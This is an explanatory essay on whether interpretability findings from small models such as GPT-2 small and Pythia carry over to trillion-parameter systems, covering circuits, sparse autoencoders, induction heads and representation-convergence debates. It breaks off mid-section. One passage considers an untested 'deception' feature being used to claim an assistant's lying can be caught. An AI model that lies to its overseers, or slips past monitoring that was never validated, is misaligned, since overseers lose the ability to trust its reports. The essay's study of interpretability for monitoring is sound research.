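# Interpretability results from small models and claims about frontier AI systems

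## How small demonstrations come to support claims about large systems

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers try to identify the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, and to show by experiment that those parts do produce it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, lists the practical aims: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying their behaviour, and predicting how they will act in untested situations. The review concludes that the field still has "considerable distance to cover" before it meets most of these aims.

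Those aims mostly concern large commercial systems, but much of the detailed evidence comes from small models, because a few people can take a small model apart and check each component. A *demonstration* is an interpretability result on one or more named models, together with the method and inputs behind it. The *target system* is the model or product that a claim concerns. If the target system differs from the models studied, someone has to extrapolate, applying the result outside the range in which it was tested. Whether that step is sound depends on details of the demonstration that people often leave out when they retell it, so it helps to begin with one demonstration in full.

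### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a stack of layers to compute a score (a *logit*) for every token that might come next. Its parameters are the learned weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations are the numbers it computes with those weights for a particular input. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a block of neurons, the MLP, processes each token position separately. The heads and the MLP both read from a running vector at each position, the residual stream, and add their results to it.

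A circuit is a set of components and connections within a model that researchers have shown to carry out a particular task. They usually test this by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and seeing what the model fails to do.

### One circuit in one small model

A competent reader would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Picking the right name is called indirect object identification (IOI), and *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does it. GPT-2 small is the smallest of a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in common first names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56 logits,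 and a gap of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.

One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that together do roughly this. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where. *Induction heads* produce the same signal less directly, using *previous token heads*, which mark the word after the first "John" as having followed that name. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) use this signal to turn the attention of the *name mover heads* away from John. The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The other two classes do not fit this procedure. *Negative name mover heads* make the correct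 answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes, and *backup name mover heads* take over the copying only when the regular name movers are missing.

Two kinds of intervention support this account. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The average preserves what those sentences share, such as the presence of a name at a given position, but erases which name it is. (Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, possibly because later parts of the model rely on the average value.) To find which heads feed which, they used *path patching*. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output, only along its direct routes to the part under study, with the same head's output on a sentence with unrelated names. If the gap between the two names then shrank sharply,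 that route mattered. They started at the output and found the heads that act on it directly, then the heads that act on those, and so on back to the beginning of the sentence.

They also tested what the heads do. In a simulation in which a name mover head attended perfectly to a name, that name came out among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Another experiment separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads send: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. By feeding in signals from altered sentences, the researchers could leave each one intact, scramble the name or invert either. The resulting logit gap came close to

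2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*,

where *position* is 1 if that signal is intact and −1 if inverted, and *name* is 1, 0 or −1 for intact, random or inverted. With both inverted the formula gives −3.30, and the measured gap was −3.16: the model now preferred John about as firmly as it had preferred Mary. Position does most of the work, which nobody would have guessed from the three-step procedure.

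Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it matches the full model's performance on its own, by ablating every attention head outside it. The logit gap fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone recovered 87% of the model's performance. This criterion is weaker than its name suggests, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well. A harder criterion, *completeness*, requires the circuit and the whole model to keep behaving alike when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit failed this test, because a search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 logits apart, nearly the size of the original gap.

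The backup heads show that an explanation can look complete when it is not. Knocking out all the regular name movers at once lowered the logit gap by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated for the loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. If they are right, a model trained without dropout might not have it, whatever its size. Their account also leaves out the MLPs. The model still did well when any single MLP after the first layer was removed, but it could not do the task once all of these were removed together.

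### How small is GPT-2 small?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and the circuit includes 18% of them. OpenAI gives the model's parameter count as 124 million and notes that an earlier figure of 117 million, which still appears in older papers, was an error.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude away from the state of the art even in 2022. They took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, and again found that only a few heads act directly on the output. However, not all of those heads attended to the two names, which suggested something more complex than the name movers in GPT-2 small. The abstract nonetheless presents the work as evidence that "a mechanistic understanding of large ML models is feasible". They defend this by analogy with model organisms in biology, where close study of one species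 leads to discoveries that hold beyond it. The analogy is a good reason to study GPT-2 small, but it doesn't show which findings will carry over to larger models.

Four years on, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines what distinguishes the prompts that the model gets wrong on the same task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit class by class but credits it to Anthropic, though most of Wang's group worked at Redwood Research.

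### Features, probes and steering

Individual neurons in a transformer are often harder to interpret than attention heads. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied this problem in a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, far simpler than GPT-2 small. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones.

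Their tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features. In symbols, an activation vector **x** becomes

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ,

where **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a direction that stands for one feature, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises two things, errors in the reconstruction and the total amount of feature activity, so that most of the *f*ᵢ are zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples, with between 512 and 131,072 features, and examined one set of 4,096 in detail. They argued that the typical feature in it had a meaning people could state.

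Two other techniques, probing and steering, often come up in claims about large systems. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe detects a correlation, so a successful one does not prove that the model uses the property. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does. The direction may come from an SAE.

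As with the IOI circuit, the framing went beyond the model studied. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer network because it was about the simplest language model that nobody understood. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a summary for a wider audience, presents the same work as "a path to breaking down complex neural networks". "Path" doesn't claim that the goal has been reached, but a reader who remembers only the headline will not know that the network had one layer.

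### The distance to current models

The largest models with publicly downloadable weights now have more than a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists 1 trillion parameters and 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, or about 3,900 heads in total, 27 times as many as in GPT-2 small. Its successor, which the company announced in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters.

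Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many alternative blocks, called experts (8 of 384 in Kimi K2 Thinking and 16 of 896 in Kimi K3). Describing their size therefore takes two parameter counts, the total and the number active per token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts Kimi K3's active count at 104 billion, under 4% of its total.

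| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Total relative to GPT-2 small | Active relative to GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 124 million | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 8,000 | about 260 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | about 22,600 | about 840 |

So the gap is a factor of hundreds or tens of thousands, depending on the count used. GPT-2 small has no experts, so the larger models also differ from it in architecture.

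Outsiders cannot do this arithmetic for the strongest systems, because their developers do not disclose parameter counts. Moonshot AI acknowledges that Kimi K3 trails the best of these proprietary models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates parameter counts from how many obscure facts a model can recall, assuming that each fact requires a minimum amount of storage. Li calibrated the method on 93 open models of known size, but its 90% prediction interval still spans a factor of about three in either direction. An estimate of 1 trillion parameters could therefore mean anything from roughly 330 billion to 3 trillion. For models with heavy safety training, the estimates are only lower bounds, because a model may decline to give facts it knows. Estimates based on a service's price and speed are somewhat tighter, but they are still uncertain by at least a factor of two and depend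 on guesses about hardware.

### Three kinds of scale

"Large" usually means that a model has many parameters. It can also refer to how much text and other data the model learned from, or to its deployment, which includes how widely people use it, what tools it has, and how long its inputs are. A system can be large in one of these senses without being large in the others.

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer network on 100 billion tokens, a great deal of text for 512 neurons. The content of the training text matters as well as the amount. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the model learned from this raw text alone, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *gpt2*. A modern assistant also goes through post-training, which turns a text predictor into something that answers questions or carries out tasks. Post-training can change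 a model a good deal without changing its size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* lists two versions of a single trillion-parameter design, a base model for researchers and builders and a post-trained one for chat and agent work. Applying a finding about the base model to the chat model is already an extrapolation, even though both have the same number of parameters.

Deployment varies just as much. OpenAI offered the GPT-2 code as a starting point for researchers and engineers to experiment with. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which accepts up to a million tokens of input, directly in a consumer app, a coding agent and a paid interface for developers. Within two weeks, on 27 July 2026, it also published the full weights so that others could modify the model and run it on their own machines, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The surrounding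 software can also alter behaviour. Moonshot AI warns that the quality of Kimi K3's output may become highly unstable if that software fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, an effect that a researcher studying the weights alone on short prompts will not see.

### Four claims that people run together

"Interpretability now works on frontier models", meaning the most capable models of the day, can stand for at least four different claims.

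1. The method can be run on a larger model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* supports a claim of this sort, since the company trained an SAE on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking and steered the model with its features, but gave no figure for the SAE's accuracy.
2. The same mechanism exists in the larger model. Someone who makes this claim about the IOI circuit has to find name movers and S-inhibition heads in the larger model, and the early look at GPT-2 medium is a reason not to take them for granted.
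3. The method is as accurate there as in the small model. A circuit that recovers 87% of performance in GPT-2 small might have a recognisable counterpart in a trillion-parameter model that recovers 30%.
4. The larger system is therefore safer, or people understand it better. A company might find a "deception" feature in its assistant and announce that it can now catch the assistant lying, without ever having tested whether the feature is active when the assistant lies.

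Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next, and the claims do not build on one another. For example, a method could be just as accurate on a larger model but reveal a quite different mechanism.

Outsiders care most about the claim about safety, and even in GPT-2 small, understanding had modest practical benefits. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a circuit that relies on spotting the repeated name should make more errors if both names are repeated. When they added a sentence with a second mention of Mary, the share of cases in which the model wrongly preferred John rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added sentence alone did not explain the increase. The result confirmed a prediction based on the mechanism, but the researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given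 enough effort, and that they did not fully understand why the examples worked.

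## Theoretical reasons for and against expecting the same mechanism in a larger model

Wang and colleagues defended their work on GPT-2 small by comparing it to research on model organisms. Biologists who study rats to learn about humans face the same difficulty as anyone who studies GPT-2 small to learn about a commercial assistant. Philosophers of science have written about this difficulty at length. Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) examines when researchers may apply a causal finding from one population to a different one.

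### The extrapolator's circle

The easiest policy is to assume that a finding carries over unless someone has a reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this simple induction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out that this policy allows researchers to extrapolate more freely when they know less about the two populations, because they can name fewer differences between them.

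A stricter policy would require evidence that the same mechanism operates in both populations. But researchers use a stand-in because they can't study the target properly. To know that the stand-in resembles the target in the ways that matter, they would already have to know how the target works, and then they wouldn't need the stand-in. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

His solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the steps that lead from cause to effect in the population they can study. They then compare the two populations only at steps where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. If any difference at steps B and C would have to produce a difference at a later step D, researchers can compare the populations at D alone, because a match there means they also match at B and C.

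Steel's main example is aflatoxins, toxins from moulds that cause cancer in rats. Researchers did not find the same effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but that correlation could have another cause, and an experiment on people would be unethical. So researchers compared stages of the process in all three species. The first phase of metabolism was similar in each, but in the second phase mice detoxified the compound very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells the resulting substance bound to DNA and led to a particular mutation, which researchers also saw in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans, although they had not traced the whole path to cancer in humans. Rat cells also had less of the bound DNA than human cells, so the effect in rats may be a lower bound for the effect in people.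 Trott adds that the rat cells were in living animals and the human cells were not, which might explain that difference.

In *Comparative process tracing* (2009), the philosopher Federica Russo sets out two conditions for Steel's inference. The mechanism in the rat must not include routes that push the outcome in opposite directions, and at least some humans must have a working version of the mechanism. If both conditions hold, we can infer that aflatoxin promotes cancer in humans, but not how strongly. The circuit in GPT-2 small fails the first condition because its negative name mover heads work against its name mover heads. When routes oppose each other, the net effect depends on their relative strength, which could differ between networks.

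Russo also objects that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of causes and effects, so showing that a cause has the same effect in the target doesn't establish that the mechanism is the same. Another philosopher, Francesco Guala, treats every extrapolation as a hypothesis that researchers still have to test in the target. Steel replies that this doesn't solve the problem of the circle. Russo thinks Guala and Steel are closer than their dispute suggests. For neural networks, the choice between their approaches depends largely on who has access to the weights.

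### Open and closed weights

Anyone with enough hardware can examine a large model whose weights are public, but the work takes a lot of effort. Comparative process tracing is a way to decide where to direct that effort. Wang and colleagues' look at GPT-2 medium is a small example, because comparing only the last stage of the circuit was enough to show that the account from GPT-2 small would need changes.

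When a larger model's weights are closed, outsiders can compare only its output with a smaller model's. Biologists who could not experiment on people could still study human cells in a dish, but outsiders have no equivalent for a closed model. Matching outputs also do not imply matching internal mechanisms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which models agreed in function even though their internal representations did not align.

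Researchers could repeat Wang and colleagues' test on a closed model by adding a second mention of Mary to the sentence. If errors rise, the model may have the GPT-2 small circuit or any other method that depends on how often a name occurs. If errors don't rise, the model as a whole doesn't behave as the circuit alone would, but the circuit could still be there with something else correcting it. The test can therefore provide evidence against a simple extrapolation, but little evidence for one.

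Outsiders can study an open model of similar size instead, but they then have to show that it resembles the closed system, which they cannot check directly without the closed system's weights. The developer has those weights and can compare the two models stage by stage.

### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

Comparing mechanisms also requires a standard for when two of them are the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, starts from the individual *model instance*, defined by its architecture, initial parameters, and training dataset. Two copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random initial weights are therefore different instances, and applying a finding about one to the other is already an extrapolation.

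Some findings cannot carry over even to a retrained copy of the same model. Suppose researchers find that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model link adjectives to their nouns, an example from Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job after retraining. A more general description of the mechanism might carry over, and Trott proposes five axes along which two mechanisms could correspond.

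| Axis | What the mechanisms share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Heads that meet the definition of an induction head appear in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | When they form during training | Several specialised circuits begin to form after about 2 to 10 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where they sit, in absolute or relative terms | Heads with a given function sit halfway through the layers in every model tested |
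| Relational | How they connect to other components | An induction head works together with a previous token head |
| Configurational | Their geometry in the space of weights or activations | Heads with a given function always occupy the same region of weight space |

The positional and configurational examples are hypothetical claims, and Trott knows of no work that has examined induction heads on the configurational axis. He regards only functional correspondence as strictly necessary. The other kinds of correspondence add confidence but do not always occur together. In his experiment on small Pythia models, heads that attend to the preceding token formed at similar times but in less consistent places.

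Which axis matters depends on how the finding will be used. A company that plans to read a property from one particular layer of its assistant needs positional correspondence, or it must search for the right layer again. A researcher who only wants to know whether large models also detect repeated names doesn't need it. Outsiders can't check any of the five axes directly in a closed model. Even for open models, developers rarely release the intermediate checkpoints needed to check the developmental axis, or several versions trained from different random starting weights. Trott also notes that the available models reflect research and commercial interests, so they are not a representative sample of possible models.

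If automated tools can soon find the circuits in every new model, the practical case for extrapolating from smaller models will be weaker, at least for anyone with access to the weights. Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory of similarity to make sense of what the tools found.

### Why a mechanism might carry over

The boldest reason to expect the same mechanism in a larger model is the universality hypothesis, which Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* (2020) after studying vision models. It holds that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said he was most struck by the similarity of the circuits. Different networks learned the same features and connected them with the same weights.

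Olah and colleagues wrote that if the universality hypothesis held in full, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features and look each one up in new models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases in which some lessons transfer. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* calls the hypothesis speculative and the extent of universality a basic open question.

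The hypothesis itself doesn't explain why different networks should arrive at the same circuit, but Trott offers a reason for some circuits. Language models all learn to predict the next token during their initial training, so most training runs should produce a mechanism that helps with this in almost any text. Induction heads are his main candidate. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". This description refers only to tokens and their order, not to concepts that people brought to the network. The same operation may extend to looser matches between similar words, which would make it useful in larger models. However, researchers disagree about how much induction heads contribute to a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

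By Trott's standard, some parts of the circuit in GPT-2 small are more likely than others to appear in a larger model. The previous token heads, duplicate token heads and induction heads are good candidates because they do simple things with tokens. The S-inhibition heads are more doubtful, since turning attention away from a repeated name is only one way to choose between two names. A "deception" feature would be a poor candidate, because deception is a human concept with only an indirect link to next-token prediction. This ranking applies Trott's argument and has no experimental support of its own. It also covers only whether a mechanism exists in the larger model, not how much of that model's behaviour the mechanism explains.

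### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A more general argument concerns representations, the vectors a network uses to encode its inputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they give both the same set of inputs. For each input, they list the *k* inputs that each network places nearest to it and compute the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of these fractions, from 0 to 1. To compare a language model with a vision model, they give the vision model images from Wikipedia and the language model the captions.

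Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. A network that has to solve more tasks has fewer representations to choose from. A larger network is more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and the researchers hypothesise that this bias grows with size.

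They add a proof for an idealised case. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together from observations that do not. Under certain assumptions, such a network represents two observations *a* and *b* by vectors whose inner product is

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / ( *P*(*a*) *P*(*b*) ) ] + constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur together. If images and sentences both record the underlying events without any loss, these probabilities are the same for both, so the two networks end up with the same inner products. Real captions lose a great deal, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Their best score between language and vision was only 0.16, and they leave it open whether the rest is noise or a major difference.

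The Platonic representation hypothesis is a better reason to expect large models to resemble each other than to trust small-model results, though people sometimes cite it for the latter. If models' representations converge as the models become more capable, small models are the ones that have not converged. Huh and colleagues say that weak models are each weak in their own way, and that a 1-million-parameter model might detect a dog quite differently from a 1-billion-parameter one. The hypothesis therefore supports extrapolating from one trillion-parameter model to another more than it supports extrapolating from GPT-2 small to either. It also concerns representations rather than mechanisms, and two networks could place the same inputs close together using different circuits.

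### Disputes over the evidence in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated data. One such score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. With *n* inputs and vectors of length *d*, the CKA between unrelated representations is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, so wider networks look more alike. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which compares each input's *k* nearest neighbours, has a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and a deeper network has more pairs that could match by chance.

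To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the entire analysis, including the search for the best layers, and counted only the similarity above a threshold set by the shuffled data. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. However, the CKA correlation weakened but did not disappear, and the language models came from three older open families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA).

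Koepke and colleagues doubt even the agreement on neighbours. The original comparison used 1,024 images with captions, and in a set that small, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between one language model and one vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. They concluded that the models share broad categories but not fine structure. Agreement with vision models also levelled off among recent language models, even as language modelling improved.

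In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that both critiques partly reflect their measurement methods. In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting for chance changed the trend in CKA with model size from positive (0.68) to strongly negative (−0.85), a drop they could predict from the features of single models. When they fixed the layer in advance instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its sign after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They also attribute the fall in neighbour overlap at least partly to scale, since an input's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million lie much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024.

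*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement on relations from agreement on distances. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds both local and global convergence in relations, and bases the global finding on minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. But in Shi and colleagues' tests, about 88% of the links shared by the two models' trees joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

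When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the data, agreement between two models of the same modality stayed high. This finding gets less attention in the dispute, but it may be the most relevant one for interpretability. It suggests that generalizing from one language model to another is better supported than the figures for agreement between language and vision models imply, at least for representations.

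*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations from different modalities align, but objects on philosophical grounds that the Platonic interpretation is unmotivated. It argues that the reality Huh and colleagues describe is a probability distribution over events, which a representation cannot converge to. This matters little for extrapolation, because two networks could resemble each other without matching reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more relevant objection, that apparent alignment may partly come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. This applies to uncorrected scores, but the agreement on neighbours remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction.

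### Why a larger model might work differently

A small network often has to use a shortcut. GPT-2 small, for example, relies on spotting the repeated name, which becomes unreliable when both names are repeated. Each failure is a bad prediction, so training pushes against the shortcut, and a larger network has the capacity for a better method. It could represent who is giving the drink to whom, and then it would not need to count names. Alternatively, it could keep the shortcut and add a correction. Huh and colleagues' point about simplicity is a reason to expect convergence here, but the simplest solution a large network can find may be one that a small network lacks the capacity to implement.

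Small models lack some abilities entirely. Huh and colleagues compared language models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and saw a pattern resembling emergence, in which performance improves abruptly instead of in step with representational alignment. A model that can't solve such problems has no circuit for solving them that researchers could study. At most, some of the parts could carry over to a larger model, such as heads that copy a number from earlier in the text, but knowing the parts would not show how the larger model combines them. Small models also lack many of the abilities that worry people in frontier models, such as carrying out a long attack on a computer system.

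Even if a mechanism carries over to a larger model, post-training can change it. Steel discusses *structure-altering interventions*, which change the causal relationships used to predict their effects. One example is an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. Nearly everyone gained at first, but two crops required fast harvests, so landowners rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and poorer villagers' wages fell. A forecast based on how the village worked before the project would have missed the fall in wages.

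Post-training may alter a network in a similar way. Trott's argument about next-token prediction doesn't cover behaviour that a model learns afterwards, such as refusing a dangerous request. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which learn from images and text together, became less similar to language models after further training on image classification. That result is about vision, and it doesn't show that chat training has the same effect on a language model's circuits. But it is a reason to test a mechanism found in a base model again in the assistant built from it.

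## Experiments that look for the same circuit in models of several sizes

The most direct way to find out whether a mechanism carries over is to look for it in models of several sizes. Induction heads are a natural place to start because Trott considers them good candidates for carrying over, and their function is simple enough that researchers can test for them in almost any transformer.

### Induction heads

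Suppose "Harry Potter" occurs early in a text, each name is a single token, and the model has just read "Harry" again. Two attention heads in different layers then make "Potter" more likely as the next token.

1. At the first "Potter", a previous token head copies in information about the token before it. The residual stream at that position now carries a record that "Harry" came just before.
2. At the second "Harry", an induction head in a later layer attends to the earlier position whose record matches the current token. Here that is the first "Potter".
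3. The induction head copies the token at that position to the output, which raises the logit of "Potter".

The procedure works for any two tokens, so it isn't a memorised table of word pairs. It needs at least two layers, because the induction head uses the previous token head's output. Researchers at Anthropic found induction heads in two-layer models made only of attention heads, but not in one-layer models.

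Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's prediction error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. The error falls further between those two points the more the model benefits from what it has already read. Their hypothesis also covers a looser kind of copying, in which the head matches tokens that are only similar to the current one.

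The researchers could not trace the wiring in large models with MLPs as they had in two-layer models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that should come next and raises that token's logit. This test does not show how a head in a large model does this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that the pair of heads is sufficient in the two-layer model, while the mechanism in larger models is more complex but follows the same principle.

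Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when most of the improvement in in-context learning also occurred. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that affected when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed to match. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Some heads that passed the copying test also did more abstract things, and the wiring in small models suggested how they could do so. Many measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, and the researchers thought a shared mechanism was the simplest explanation.

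They graded this evidence separately for each class of model.

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The bottom right cell matters most for frontier models, and Olsson and colleagues warned that such correlational evidence could be confounded. The argument from smoothness is also weaker than it looks, because a model's total in-context learning can change smoothly with size while each kind of head's share of it shifts a great deal.

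### Function-vector heads

"In-context learning" more often means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A prompt might pair ten English words with their French translations and then give an eleventh English word for the model to translate. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested which heads this ability depends on in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven came from Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. The others were the four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

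The alternative to the induction head is the function-vector (FV) head, whose output encodes the task itself, such as "translate into French". To find FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. The head's FV score is the resulting increase in the model's score for the correct answer.

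Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector (FV) score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But in most models the top FV heads still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. An experiment that removes "the induction heads" will therefore remove some heads that also act as FV heads. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top FV heads, then ablated FV heads while sparing the top induction heads.

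In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy on few-example tasks about as much as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced it severely. The gap between the two widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect, so studying only that model would have given no reason to expect FV heads to matter so much more in the larger ones.

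Both kinds of head exist at every size tested, so a search for induction heads would have found them in every model. But how much of the behaviour each kind explained changed with model size. Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence against strong versions of the universality hypothesis.

The results differ on the measure Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the difference in prediction error between early and late tokens more than removing FV heads did, though the gap shrank as the models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. This seems to conflict with the "strong, causal" grade for small models with MLPs, but Yin and Steinhardt did not remove heads that scored high as both induction and FV heads, which may explain some of the disagreement. Their results are compatible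 with Olsson and colleagues' claim about prediction error, but count against the more popular claim that induction heads are how large models learn a task from examples.

Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached the opposite conclusion in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Ablating even a few induction heads lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, bringing it close to chance. On language tasks, it removed most of the benefit of examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar effect before they controlled for the overlap between the two kinds of head, and they suspect that the overlap explains Crosbie and Shutova's finding. This is a good objection to the result on language tasks, but it applies less clearly to the result on abstract patterns, because Yin and Steinhardt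 tested natural-language tasks, and abstract patterns may depend more on matching and copying.

Many FV heads began as induction heads and changed during training, but no FV head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the FV mechanism easier to learn. If so, induction heads could help a large model acquire in-context learning even if they are not important to how the finished model does it.

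### A whole circuit at several sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for entire circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. EleutherAI had published 154 snapshots of each model, so the researchers could follow the circuits through 300 billion tokens of training. They chose four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), matching a pronoun to a name, matching a verb to its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

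To find a circuit, they estimated how much altering each connection between components would change the output. They then took the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. For IOI, they also checked each step of the procedure with path patching, which Wang and colleagues had used on GPT-2 small.

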